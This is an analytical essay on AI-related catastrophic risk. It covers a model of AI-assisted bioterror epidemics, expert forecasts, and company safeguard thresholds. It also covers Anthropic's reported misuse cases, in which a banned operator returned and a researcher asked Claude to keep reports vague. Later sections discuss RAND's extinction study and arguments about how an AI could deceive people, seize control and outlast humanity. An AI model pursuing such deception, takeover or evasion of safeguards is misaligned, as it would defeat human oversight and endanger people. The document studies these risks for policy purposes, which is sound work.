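We can find which number matters most by moving each in turn to either end of Righetti's 90 per cent range, for all three groups at once, while keeping the other numbers fixed. We start from the 0.17 per cent calculated above.

| Quantity changed | Yearly chance of an epidemic | High end compared with low end |
|---|---|---|
| O: success outside the laboratory | 0.09–0.29% | 3 times |
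| E: growth into an epidemic | 0.09–0.35% | 4 times |
| A: number of people | 0.06–0.43% | 7 times |
| L: success in the laboratory | 0.03–0.49% | 14 times |
| R: willingness to try | 0.02–2.0% | 100 times |

Willingness to try matters by far the most, and no test of an AI system measures it. Uncertainty about it alone changes the result more than adding AI help does. D has an equally wide range, but it affects only the number of deaths. Better laboratory trials would therefore narrow one important uncertainty but not the largest. Righetti thinks government agencies with secret information about foiled plots may be able to estimate R better.

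The predicted effect of AI also depends partly on R. We can add the changes in the scenario one by one:

1. Raising the success rate of science graduates from 1 to 11 per cent, which is what the imagined trial would measure, takes the chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to 0.57 per cent.
2. Doubling the success rate of PhDs and raising that of everyone else tenfold takes it to 0.81 per cent.
3. Doubling the willingness of everyone without a PhD takes it to 1.4 per cent.

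Only the first step would come from a test result. The second is a judgement about how help for graduates would carry over to other people. For the third, Righetti reasons that more people will try something if they expect it to work. That is plausible, but AI could also make other kinds of attack easier, and someone who wants to cause harm might choose one of those instead.

Help with planning, the second of the two tests, has no separate effect in the calculation. If AI lets more people succeed in the laboratory, the average person who gets that far will be less exceptional and more likely to fail later. Righetti assumes that better plans roughly make up for this, so O stays the same.

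Two changes made together can also raise expected deaths much more than the same changes made separately. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success of science graduates, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one person in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, expected deaths passed 100,000. A company that looked only at its own test results would miss this. It could release a model that is fairly safe while few people want to misuse it, but becomes much more dangerous after a widely reported attack inspires imitators.

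### What other forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Models have since far outscored individual virologists on such questions, so at least part of that condition has probably been met.

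The survey's fivefold rise is close to the sevenfold rise in Righetti's study and the sixfold rise among his reviewers. But the survey's question has a higher death threshold and is not limited to lone attackers, so its 0.3 per cent and his 0.15 per cent do not measure the same thing.

The two estimates are not independent either. Righetti used answers from this survey to choose several of his numbers, and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants. If the experts in the survey were wrong about how hard laboratory work is, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction. The median answers also don't represent a shared view, because the experts' answers on laboratory success covered several powers of ten and they split into two camps on whether a suitable virus design already exists.

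*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a third survey, in which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned more than 100 national-security experts. Seventy per cent think AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. This result is easier to misread than the other two because it is compatible with almost any level of risk. An expert would agree with the statement whether they thought the yearly chance had risen from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent or from 5 to 10 per cent.

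The forecasters did think that people could undo much of the increase. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's survey, they expected that safeguards on AI, together with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk almost back to where it started. The round numbers above show how this could work. If safeguards denied AI's help to nine would-be attackers in ten, the chance of an epidemic would be

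0.9 × 0.17% + 0.1 × 1.4% ≈ 0.29%

instead of 1.4 per cent. The nine in ten is an invented figure, and a determined attacker may be better than average at getting round safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a similar view from RAND, which set out nine ways to reduce the danger and described it as potentially catastrophic yet manageable.

### When a test result triggers safeguards

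AI companies decide in advance which protections a model needs if it has certain abilities. They can therefore act without an agreed estimate of the risk, and without knowing how many people would want to misuse the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules meant to prevent "severe harm". Under the 2025 version, quoted by Righetti, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That version has two levels for biology. A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and as Critical if it could help experts create dangerous new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI still uses both labels, as in its rating of GPT-6.2.

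Righetti argues that his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each life at about $8.75 million, which makes the loss roughly $100 billion. The number of deaths is the better argument, because the dollar figure is a value that economists place on lives, while OpenAI's definition refers to economic damage. He also treats a small chance of millions of deaths as equivalent to thousands of certain ones, which is reasonable for setting priorities but is not part of OpenAI's definition.

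Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. According to gentic.news, it calls these CB-1 and CB-2, and it judged that its Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models had reached only CB-1 but added protections against both kinds of weapon.

Anthropic said the stricter safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, called AI Safety Level 3, were also a precaution. It had not established that the model was over the threshold.

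Such caution makes sense when a test can't settle the question. gentic.news points out that if a company must prove that a model has crossed a line before it acts, gaps in the evidence will always favour the conclusion that it hasn't. Intermediate warning levels could correct this. But precautions can also hinder vaccine research, because a filter that blocks knowledge useful to an attacker will often tend to block knowledge that vaccine developers need.

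The thresholds also cover only part of the chain. A company can test whether a model improves laboratory work or planning, which correspond to L and O. It has no test for R, and it can't control how well health authorities respond. So the public can learn from a model's rating how much help the model could give, but two models with the same rating could pose quite different risks if one was released during a wave of terrorism.

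### Scientists instead of novices

Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI could make the biggest difference to them. He says his result is best seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. The most detailed public evidence of real use concerns a kind of user very different from lone attackers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could support developing biological weapons. All involved working scientists, most with links to a state or its military. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

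- In the first case, a researcher wanted help with an application for funding. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests. It banned the accounts behind the service through which they came, but the operator was back within days.
- In the second, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.
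- In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete funding application for a state-linked laboratory in about an hour.
- The fourth and fifth cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. Both projects had largely medical aims and belonged to state-supported research programmes. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to keep parts of the progress reports vague.

Anthropic says its filters did not stop the work in the last three cases, though it later banned the accounts in the toxin cases. Several headlines nevertheless said that Anthropic had blocked these efforts, including ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Anthropic says it designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge whether a trained scientist's research on something new was for medicine or for harm. It doubts that any filter could make that judgment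 reliably, and wants to offer its most capable biology tools only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, an expert on biological weapons, similarly cautions in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that the cases do not establish that a weapons programme exists. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

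Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, is more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he says that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so it is imperative to deny their researchers such capable models. If he is right about those countries, a scientist might contribute to a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic gives the Soviet Union's programme as a precedent, since most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This precedent is a reason to investigate state-linked research, but it doesn't show what these five scientists were working towards. Their secrecy is also weak evidence of harmful intent, because Anthropic does not offer the service in their countries and even someone with a harmless project had a reason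 to hide.

We therefore can't use the cases to judge whether Righetti's 1.0 per cent is too high or too low. They concern a part of the risk he left out, and his six numbers do not fit it well. A state laboratory already has trained staff, equipment and legal access to materials, so L and O would be high without AI. It would make little sense to multiply the number of scientists by the chance that each decides to attack, because a government makes that decision. It would have to consider retaliation and, if the disease spreads, the possibility that it could reach the government's own people.

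AI would also help a professional differently, mostly by saving time, whereas a novice may need it to do the work at all. Saving days on a funding application does little to shorten a project that requires months of experiments. Help with choosing and interpreting the experiments could matter more, especially from models stronger than those in the five cases, none of which involved Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models.

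Research of this kind can also cause harm without any intent to attack. Anthropic mentions that a damaging laboratory accident could happen in the second case. If AI lets more laboratories do dangerous experiments, or lets the same laboratories do more of them, an accidental release could become more likely. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to know how many such experiments take place and how often something escapes.

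None of the five cases involves a lone novice, but this is not good evidence that lone novices are harmless or rare. Anthropic chose the cases as examples of notable activity, and a person planning an attack alone might leave few traces, give up when a filter blocks a request, or use another company's model. The cases do show that a safety policy designed only for novices would barely address some of a company's most capable users. At present the company also has to decide for itself which of those users to trust. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC7 San Francisco, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says this is an uncomfortable position for firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because they are expected to make value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

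## Could any of these routes kill everyone?

Righetti's calculation counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. An epidemic at that threshold would leave more than 99.999 per cent of humanity alive, so the calculation is almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at RAND, one of the few studies to examine extinction route by route. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and that they could not rule out extinction by disease. They were most worried about deliberate heating of the planet, though they could not say what AI would contribute to it.

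### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the project. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all.

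They counted only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation. They also asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This avoided the dispute about what goals an advanced system would have, but it means the study gives no probability of extinction. Vermeer doubts that such figures help governments. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent.

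The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario could be quite plausible without refuting it. The team also couldn't have proved the hypothesis by examining three routes, since there may be others. Their findings about each route are therefore more useful than whether the hypothesis was refuted.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could give it a part in the decision, it could deceive the decision-makers, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes their view that safeguards prevent this "at present", but that the situation could change if states bring AI into the chain of decisions.

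Their other nuclear finding does not depend on safeguards. They think some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not ruin all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the sky than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The last comparison is weak support, since a smaller shock might still wipe out a species that depends on crops. The famine research is better support, because even the 6 billion deaths that Robock and colleagues expect from the largest war would leave more than a billion people alive.

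A newer assessment sounds more pessimistic. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that a commission of dozens of experts for the medical journal The Lancet examined 17 threats to health this century and gave two of them "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to create biological weapons. The commission considers both outcomes improbable. Its view differs less from RAND's than it seems to, because Vermeer and colleagues concluded that a single nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction, not that it never could. However, the commission's rating does not explain how the last survivors of a famine would die.

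The team reached no verdict on disease. They thought an engineered disease could in principle kill nearly everyone it infected and spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The attacker would have to kill them separately, after the pandemic had already destroyed much of the society the attacker relied on. ABC News adds that the report imagines people, not an autonomous AI system, overseeing and carrying out such an attack, which would make it a case of misuse.

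Deliberate global warming came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and the team judged that a large enough deliberate release could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report also says it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental".

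Living on a remote island is no protection against a hotter planet, so anything that prevents extinction by this route has to act before the warming happens. Somebody would have to run an enormous industrial operation without other people noticing and stopping it. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere would make that difficult. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The investigation took several years, but an operation large enough to threaten the whole species would be far more conspicuous.

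### What 800,000 survivors could do

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty of extinction with a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. Out of 8 billion, that would leave

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

people alive, roughly the population of San Francisco. He thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Mortality would have to reach 99.9999 per cent to bring the number down to 8,000.

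A single mortality figure hides the difference between people who survive an infection and people who never catch it. Suppose that a disease reaches 99 per cent of humanity and kills 99.99 per cent of those it reaches. The number of survivors is

8 billion × (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 81 million

and about 80 million of them were never infected. Isolation accounts for nearly all the survivors, which is why the dispersal of humanity matters so much to the argument. There is a small precedent. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept infected ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let one dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

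How people survive also affects whether they can rebuild. If one person in 10,000 happened to be immune, about 800,000 people would survive worldwide, but a city of a million would have only 100 of them and most villages would have none. These survivors would be strangers with no working farms or hospitals. If the same number lived in remote towns and islands that the disease had missed, they would still have their families, boats, fields and local governments. Vermeer's few thousand could probably rebuild from communities like these, but if they were scattered immune survivors, they would first have to find one another.

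Rebuilding would be slow in either case. A population of 5,000 that grew by 1 per cent a year would need about 1,400 years to reach 8 billion again, and for much of that time it could die out through bad luck. The RAND report makes this point too. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, it warns that the risk of extinction could remain high even with a viable population, because the survivors would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Suppose, with invented figures, that an isolated group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year. Over a thousand years the chance is

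1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If there were ten such groups and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Dispersal therefore helps people recover as well as survive, unless a long drought or a second epidemic strikes all the groups at once. A group's extinction may also become inevitable long before its last member dies. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from completed extinction, and say that anyone who infers the second from the first must state the biological and technological assumptions that connect them.

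One large forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, rather than none, so an outcome from which Vermeer thinks humanity could recover might count there as extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to calculate the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one happened, would cause extinction. The chance is 0.2 per cent according to the superforecasters and 3.9 per cent according to the subject experts. These forecasts are older than nearly all the AI tests described above, and the two groups differ about twentyfold, but both considered extinction unlikely even if such a pandemic happened.

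### The four capabilities

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

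They say an attempt would fail if any of these were missing. They also find it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without intending to, since developers are making AI more autonomous and have already seen models scheme and deceive.

RAND's three cases require an objective of causing extinction because of the routes RAND chose. Vermeer says that none of the three could cause extinction by accident, which seems right for a worldwide release of gas that somebody has to hide. But the cases do not test accounts such as Critch's Production Web, in which nobody sets out to kill anyone. The objective could also come from a group of people who wanted to end humanity and used an obedient system as a tool.

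The other three capabilities can partly substitute for one another, so their probabilities are not independent. A system with plenty of robots needs less help from people, and one that can persuade people needs fewer robots, at least while there are people left to persuade. Whether the system must outlast people depends on the case. It must in the disease case, because some communities would remain after the pandemic. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for the heating case leaves this out, and gas already in the air would need no maintenance.

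An attacker might also combine methods, and then no single method would have to reach everyone. This possibility, which the report acknowledges, makes it less reassuring that each route falls short on its own. To kill everyone, the attacker would still need a way to reach the people whom all the methods missed.

Vermeer argues against halting AI development. He says people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He would rather see fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. These measures follow from the analysis, because most of them would protect people whether or not AI caused the catastrophe.

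The case against a halt does not follow from the study's findings in the same way. To weigh the benefits of AI against a catastrophe, a government needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and the study does not give one. Someone who believed AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction could accept all the study's findings on the three routes and still want a halt.

### Control first, extinction later

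A month after the study appeared, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory published a rebuttal, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that Vermeer and colleagues gave no reason why a future AI system would restrict itself to nuclear war, disease and climate. In the Observatory's view, they were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves, which is unlikely to work.

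This is the chess argument again, but it applies better here because the hypothesis covers every possible scenario. However, people who believe in other routes have trouble describing them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. A reader of the Observatory's post asked for one example of a strategy that would work, and the post does not contain one. An unknown method would also face some of the same obstacles as the known ones. It would have to reach people on remote islands or change the whole planet, and the system using it would have to keep running while society collapsed.

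The Observatory's better argument is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory puts the deaths at 1,150 in a country of 9 million:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01%

It argues that an AI system could take control in a similar way and could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". On this view, RAND measured the wrong thing, because gaining control requires a tiny number of deaths compared with extinction.

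One commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could kill everyone. RAND did limit it that way, but the Observatory can fairly raise a slower route that also ends in extinction. However, that route replaces one unexplained step with several, because the system has to gain control, keep it, and later kill everyone.

The bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how much force is needed to gain control of a country. A German army had invaded four days earlier and was already deep inside the Netherlands. The bombing hastened the end of a campaign that the Dutch were losing, so the 1,150 deaths don't reflect most of the force that made them surrender. An AI system would need something equivalent to that army. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate the media until people lost the will to resist, or steal money and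 hire helpers.

Both are possible, but people would have defences. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yann LeCun predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The assistants would offer no protection if they sided with the hostile system, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect them to.

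The Dutch also surrendered because they expected to live. Germany had threatened to bomb another city, and surrender looked safer than fighting on. People who knew they would be exterminated after surrendering would not have that reason to stop fighting. A system could therefore rely on surrender only if it hid its intention to kill everyone, or formed that intention after taking control.

It would then have to stay in control. In a reply under the post, a defender of its argument says that there would be no hurry, because humanity would probably never regain control and the system would have billions of years to carry out any plan. German control of the Netherlands lasted five years, until foreign armies ended it. A system that ruled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear, and software does not grow old or leave a disputed succession, so it might last much longer than any human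 dictatorship. But even a small risk adds up. If the system had a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, the chance that it would still be in control after 500 years would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Roman Yampolskiy uses similar reasoning against people who hope to control AI. According to Koçak and colleagues, he compares guaranteeing safety to keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more. A system that had to dominate humanity for centuries would also need to make remarkably few mistakes, although it could survive any that people failed to exploit.

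A system could avoid this problem by killing people soon after it took control. But it would then face the obstacles RAND identified, because a rapid campaign would cause collapse and drive people to remote places, both of which make extinction hard. A slower campaign would require the system to prevent revolt for longer.

The same defender says that whoever controls a population can "by definition" do whatever they want with it, and points to historical genocides. But real rulers depend on people to carry out their orders. Those who carried out genocides generally expected to survive them, whereas a plan to kill everyone would kill the helpers too, so the system would have to deceive them until very late or do without them. It would also need a motive. The Observatory says only that extinction could follow "if desired", and a ruler with nothing to fear from people lacks one of the usual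 motives for killing them.

The Observatory is more convincing when it says that RAND's full report is more worrying than Vermeer's article. By its account, the report takes two of the three nuclear possibilities, deception and unauthorised control, seriously as dangers, and finds it plausible that various people could carry out an attack with a new pathogen in future. These are good reasons to act, but they concern catastrophe rather than extinction. The Observatory is also a little unfair to describe RAND's advice as "wait and see", since Vermeer recommends several precautions.

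### Could AI manage without people?

AI depends on people to run power stations, cool and repair data centers, and make chips in factories with suppliers in many countries. In the disease scenario, the RAND report says that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then stop working while isolated communities were still alive. The reader who commented on Clymer's story raised the same problem.

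This is a good argument that an attack by today's AI would fail to cause extinction, though billions of people could die before the machines stopped. It is less convincing as an argument that no attack would happen. A system might hold back if it wanted to keep running and understood how much it relied on people. A reckless system might attack anyway, and so might a person who was using an obedient system and did not care what happened to it.

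An AI system might not need the whole world economy, because a few computers with their own solar panels could run for years. But to cross an ocean or otherwise act in the physical world, it would still need vehicles, spare parts and something to do the repairs.

Robots are the obvious answer. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and says that existing good practice for machines connected to computers could reduce the danger if people applied it properly. The Observatory thinks that robots with general abilities may not be far off, but gives no evidence about when they will arrive.

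Taking over robots is much easier than replacing the industry that makes them. Suppose that a system seized 10 million robots, that they broke down at random after five years on average, and that nobody built any more. After twenty years it would have

10 million × e^(−20/5) ≈ 180,000

left, and fewer still if they ran short of parts or power. To last indefinitely, the robots would have to build their own replacements, along with the mines, power stations and chip factories that this requires. A system that only had to outlast the remaining people could manage with less, so full independence is not strictly necessary for extinction. How much less depends on how many communities had survived, how well they had hidden and how long they could hold out, and nobody has worked this out.

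Robotics also fills a gap in the Observatory's account. A system that took control without causing a collapse could keep people working in the power stations and factories while they built the machines that would replace them. That would avoid the problem that defeats a sudden attack. But it would take years, during which the system would depend on workers who could strike, sabotage the machines or realise what they were building. Once the robots could do all the work, including making more robots, people would lose that leverage, and the system would no longer need to keep anyone alive.

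## What would a full causal account contain, and how much can be published?

RAND could not work out what AI would contribute to heating the planet, and its critics did not explain how an AI system would keep control long enough to kill everyone. Safety engineers have methods for finding gaps like these before an accident, and a few researchers have adapted them to AI. The methods are good at showing which steps a scenario needs and how they connect, but much worse at showing how likely each step is. A complete account of some routes would also be dangerous to publish.

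### Fault trees

A fault tree puts the accident at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that one is enough. For example, if a fire kills a sleeping family only if it starts at night and the smoke alarm fails, an AND gate joins those two events. An OR gate joins the two faults that could make the alarm fail, a flat battery and a broken sensor. Engineers have long used fault trees to study nuclear power stations.

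Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains the power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- It is possible to create a superintelligence in this way.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate humanity.
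- People try and fail to give the AI safe goals, or do not try.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Three of the six conditions branch further. People could build the starting AI in any of several ways. One of them, copying a human brain into software, would need three steps to succeed. An attempt to make the goals safe could fail because the theory was wrong, the code contained a mistake or somebody interfered. The diagram also shows where people could intervene, for example through review boards with the power to stop risky projects.

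The tree's inputs are published arguments, many from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rather than measurements. Every event in the tree either happens or doesn't, and none is assigned a probability. Several branches also end in a box for "other" causes, whose probability is very hard to estimate because nobody has named them.

In places, Barrett and Baum don't know which gate to draw. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, such as goals that stay the same as it changes. Perhaps any one of the four would be enough, or perhaps an AI needs all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each measure has a 50 per cent chance of failing and that the failures are independent. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do:

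0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough:

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

The same four estimates therefore give a risk of 6 or 94 per cent. Better estimates would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is about how safety works. Barrett and Baum mark such gates "AND/OR?", which is more honest than guessing. Elsewhere, they write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* the finished superintelligence escapes, but in the next sentence they require both. Their own definition of containment requires both. If each has a 50 per cent chance of happening, using "or" by mistake would triple the estimated risk from 25 to 75 per cent.

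The tree shows how an AI might become able to cause a catastrophe, but not how it would cause one. Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" almost undefined, but they assume that humanity's loss of control is not a catastrophe in itself. Their model therefore excludes a comfortable but permanent disempowerment.

In 2013 they and a colleague analysed accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Fault trees suit that subject better than superintelligence, because there are records of some false alarms but none of a superintelligence escaping.

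### Flowcharts with a precedent

Chin's diagrams are simpler but continue as far as the harm. Each starts with a hazard (a potential source of harm), which leads to an event and then to its consequences. The diagrams cover six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Chin also classifies each risk in seven ways, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or many cause it.

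The flowcharts are most useful for deciding where to put safeguards. People can act against biological misuse early, by limiting what a model can do, or late, by containing an outbreak. Nearly all safeguards against a sudden takeover have to come early. Safeguards against gradual loss of control have to come late, because the hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which most people want. They have to deal with the effects, for instance by making sure that people without work can still afford to live.

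Chin acknowledges that he follows only one scenario for each risk and estimates neither probability nor severity. His sources also vary widely. The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction in which an AI makes biological weapons and drones, and redrawing the story as a flowchart adds no evidence for it. In the pathway to war between states, Chin describes the event only as one that "could be triggered by any event", which leaves unexplained the step that a historian of a real war would spend most of a book on.

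Some of the classifications are doubtful too. Chin puts biological attacks among the risks that mostly harm those directly involved, yet most victims of an epidemic would have had nothing to do with the attack. Because he uses the classifications to select safeguards, his selection for biological attacks omits the measures he recommends for protecting third parties.

For each risk, Chin also describes a historical precedent. One is the 2001 anthrax letters, which were sent to American politicians and journalists and killed five people. Investigators concluded that the attacker had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment, so we can learn little from the case about what AI could do for an amateur. For gradual loss of control, Chin uses the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cut almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. The market rebounded within half an hour.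 Like the British power cut of 2019, this failure spread quickly and then stopped.

### Stories for underwriters

Neither kind of diagram produces a numerical estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get one. It starts from the fact that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, a problem that arises before anyone can assign probabilities. People also tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen.

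Their model is an American insurance programme in which insurers must estimate what they would lose in a terrorist attack that has never happened. Officials write the scenario in detail, down to the time and place. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
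2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates when real events occur.
4. The agency combines the results into an overall estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, and starts on another story.

A good story has to include at least one earlier decision that, if made differently, would have prevented the catastrophe. This requirement is useful because a story without such a decision gives nobody anything to do. Carpenter and colleagues would also keep the writers independent of the underwriters.

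The basic calculation multiplies how often an event happens by its average cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain catastrophe would happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion. The expected loss is

1/200 × $400 billion = $2 billion a year

Suppose also that an analyst who did not take part in the exercise would have a 30 per cent chance of thinking of this catastrophe anyway. On average, such an analyst would miss

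(1 − 0.3) × $2 billion = $1.4 billion a year

and this is what the exercise gains if the underwriters are right. Whether they are right is the difficulty. Underwriters usually have records of past claims to work from, but here both of their numbers are judgements, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe "there is no reality check". When they allow for mistakes, they assume that overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

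If the underwriters consistently put the loss too high, the exercise could be worse than not holding it. In the example, an average estimate above $3.4 billion would be further from the truth than the estimate of the analyst who stayed at home. That threshold is only 1.7 times the true loss, whereas experts on biological attacks differ by factors of ten or more. Carpenter and colleagues discuss the danger of overestimates separately, because they could lead a regulator to ban something useful. A government might still prefer overestimating a danger to overlooking it.

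An agency could test the underwriters by including disguised historical near-disasters, whose outcomes it knows, among the cases they assess. This would expose underwriters who are always too alarmed or too calm, though it would not show that they could judge events unlike any in history.

### What the EU requires

Developers of the most advanced models already have a reason to write scenarios. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories.

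Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. If a scenario involves people misusing a model, the company's testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help from it as those people would be.

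The code doesn't specify what a scenario has to contain. It calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, and its glossary circularly defines a scenario as a scenario in which a risk might materialise. A company may express its estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". The code therefore permits both a careful causal account and a paragraph as thin as the ones critics complain about.

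CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement up to its publication of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is less clear about scenarios than about tests.

### Eight questions for a scenario

A reader can go further than the code does by asking eight questions. For an example with no technical secrets, suppose a general advises the leader of a nuclear-armed state. An AI system summarises reports from radar stations and wrongly states that a rival has launched missiles. The general passes this on to the leader as fact.

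| | What to ask | The false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what causes the harm, and on purpose? | A faulty summary and a general who trusts it. Nobody wants a war. |
| Access | What can they reach or control? | The general can reach the leader within minutes. The software can't launch anything. |
| Steps | What has to happen, in what order? | The general believes the summary, the leader orders a strike, crews obey, and the rival fires back. |
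| Barriers | What could stop each step? | Other sensors, other advisers, a call to the rival, or a leader who decides to wait. |
| Time | Can the barriers act soon enough? | A missile takes about half an hour between Russia and the United States, and less from a nearby submarine. |
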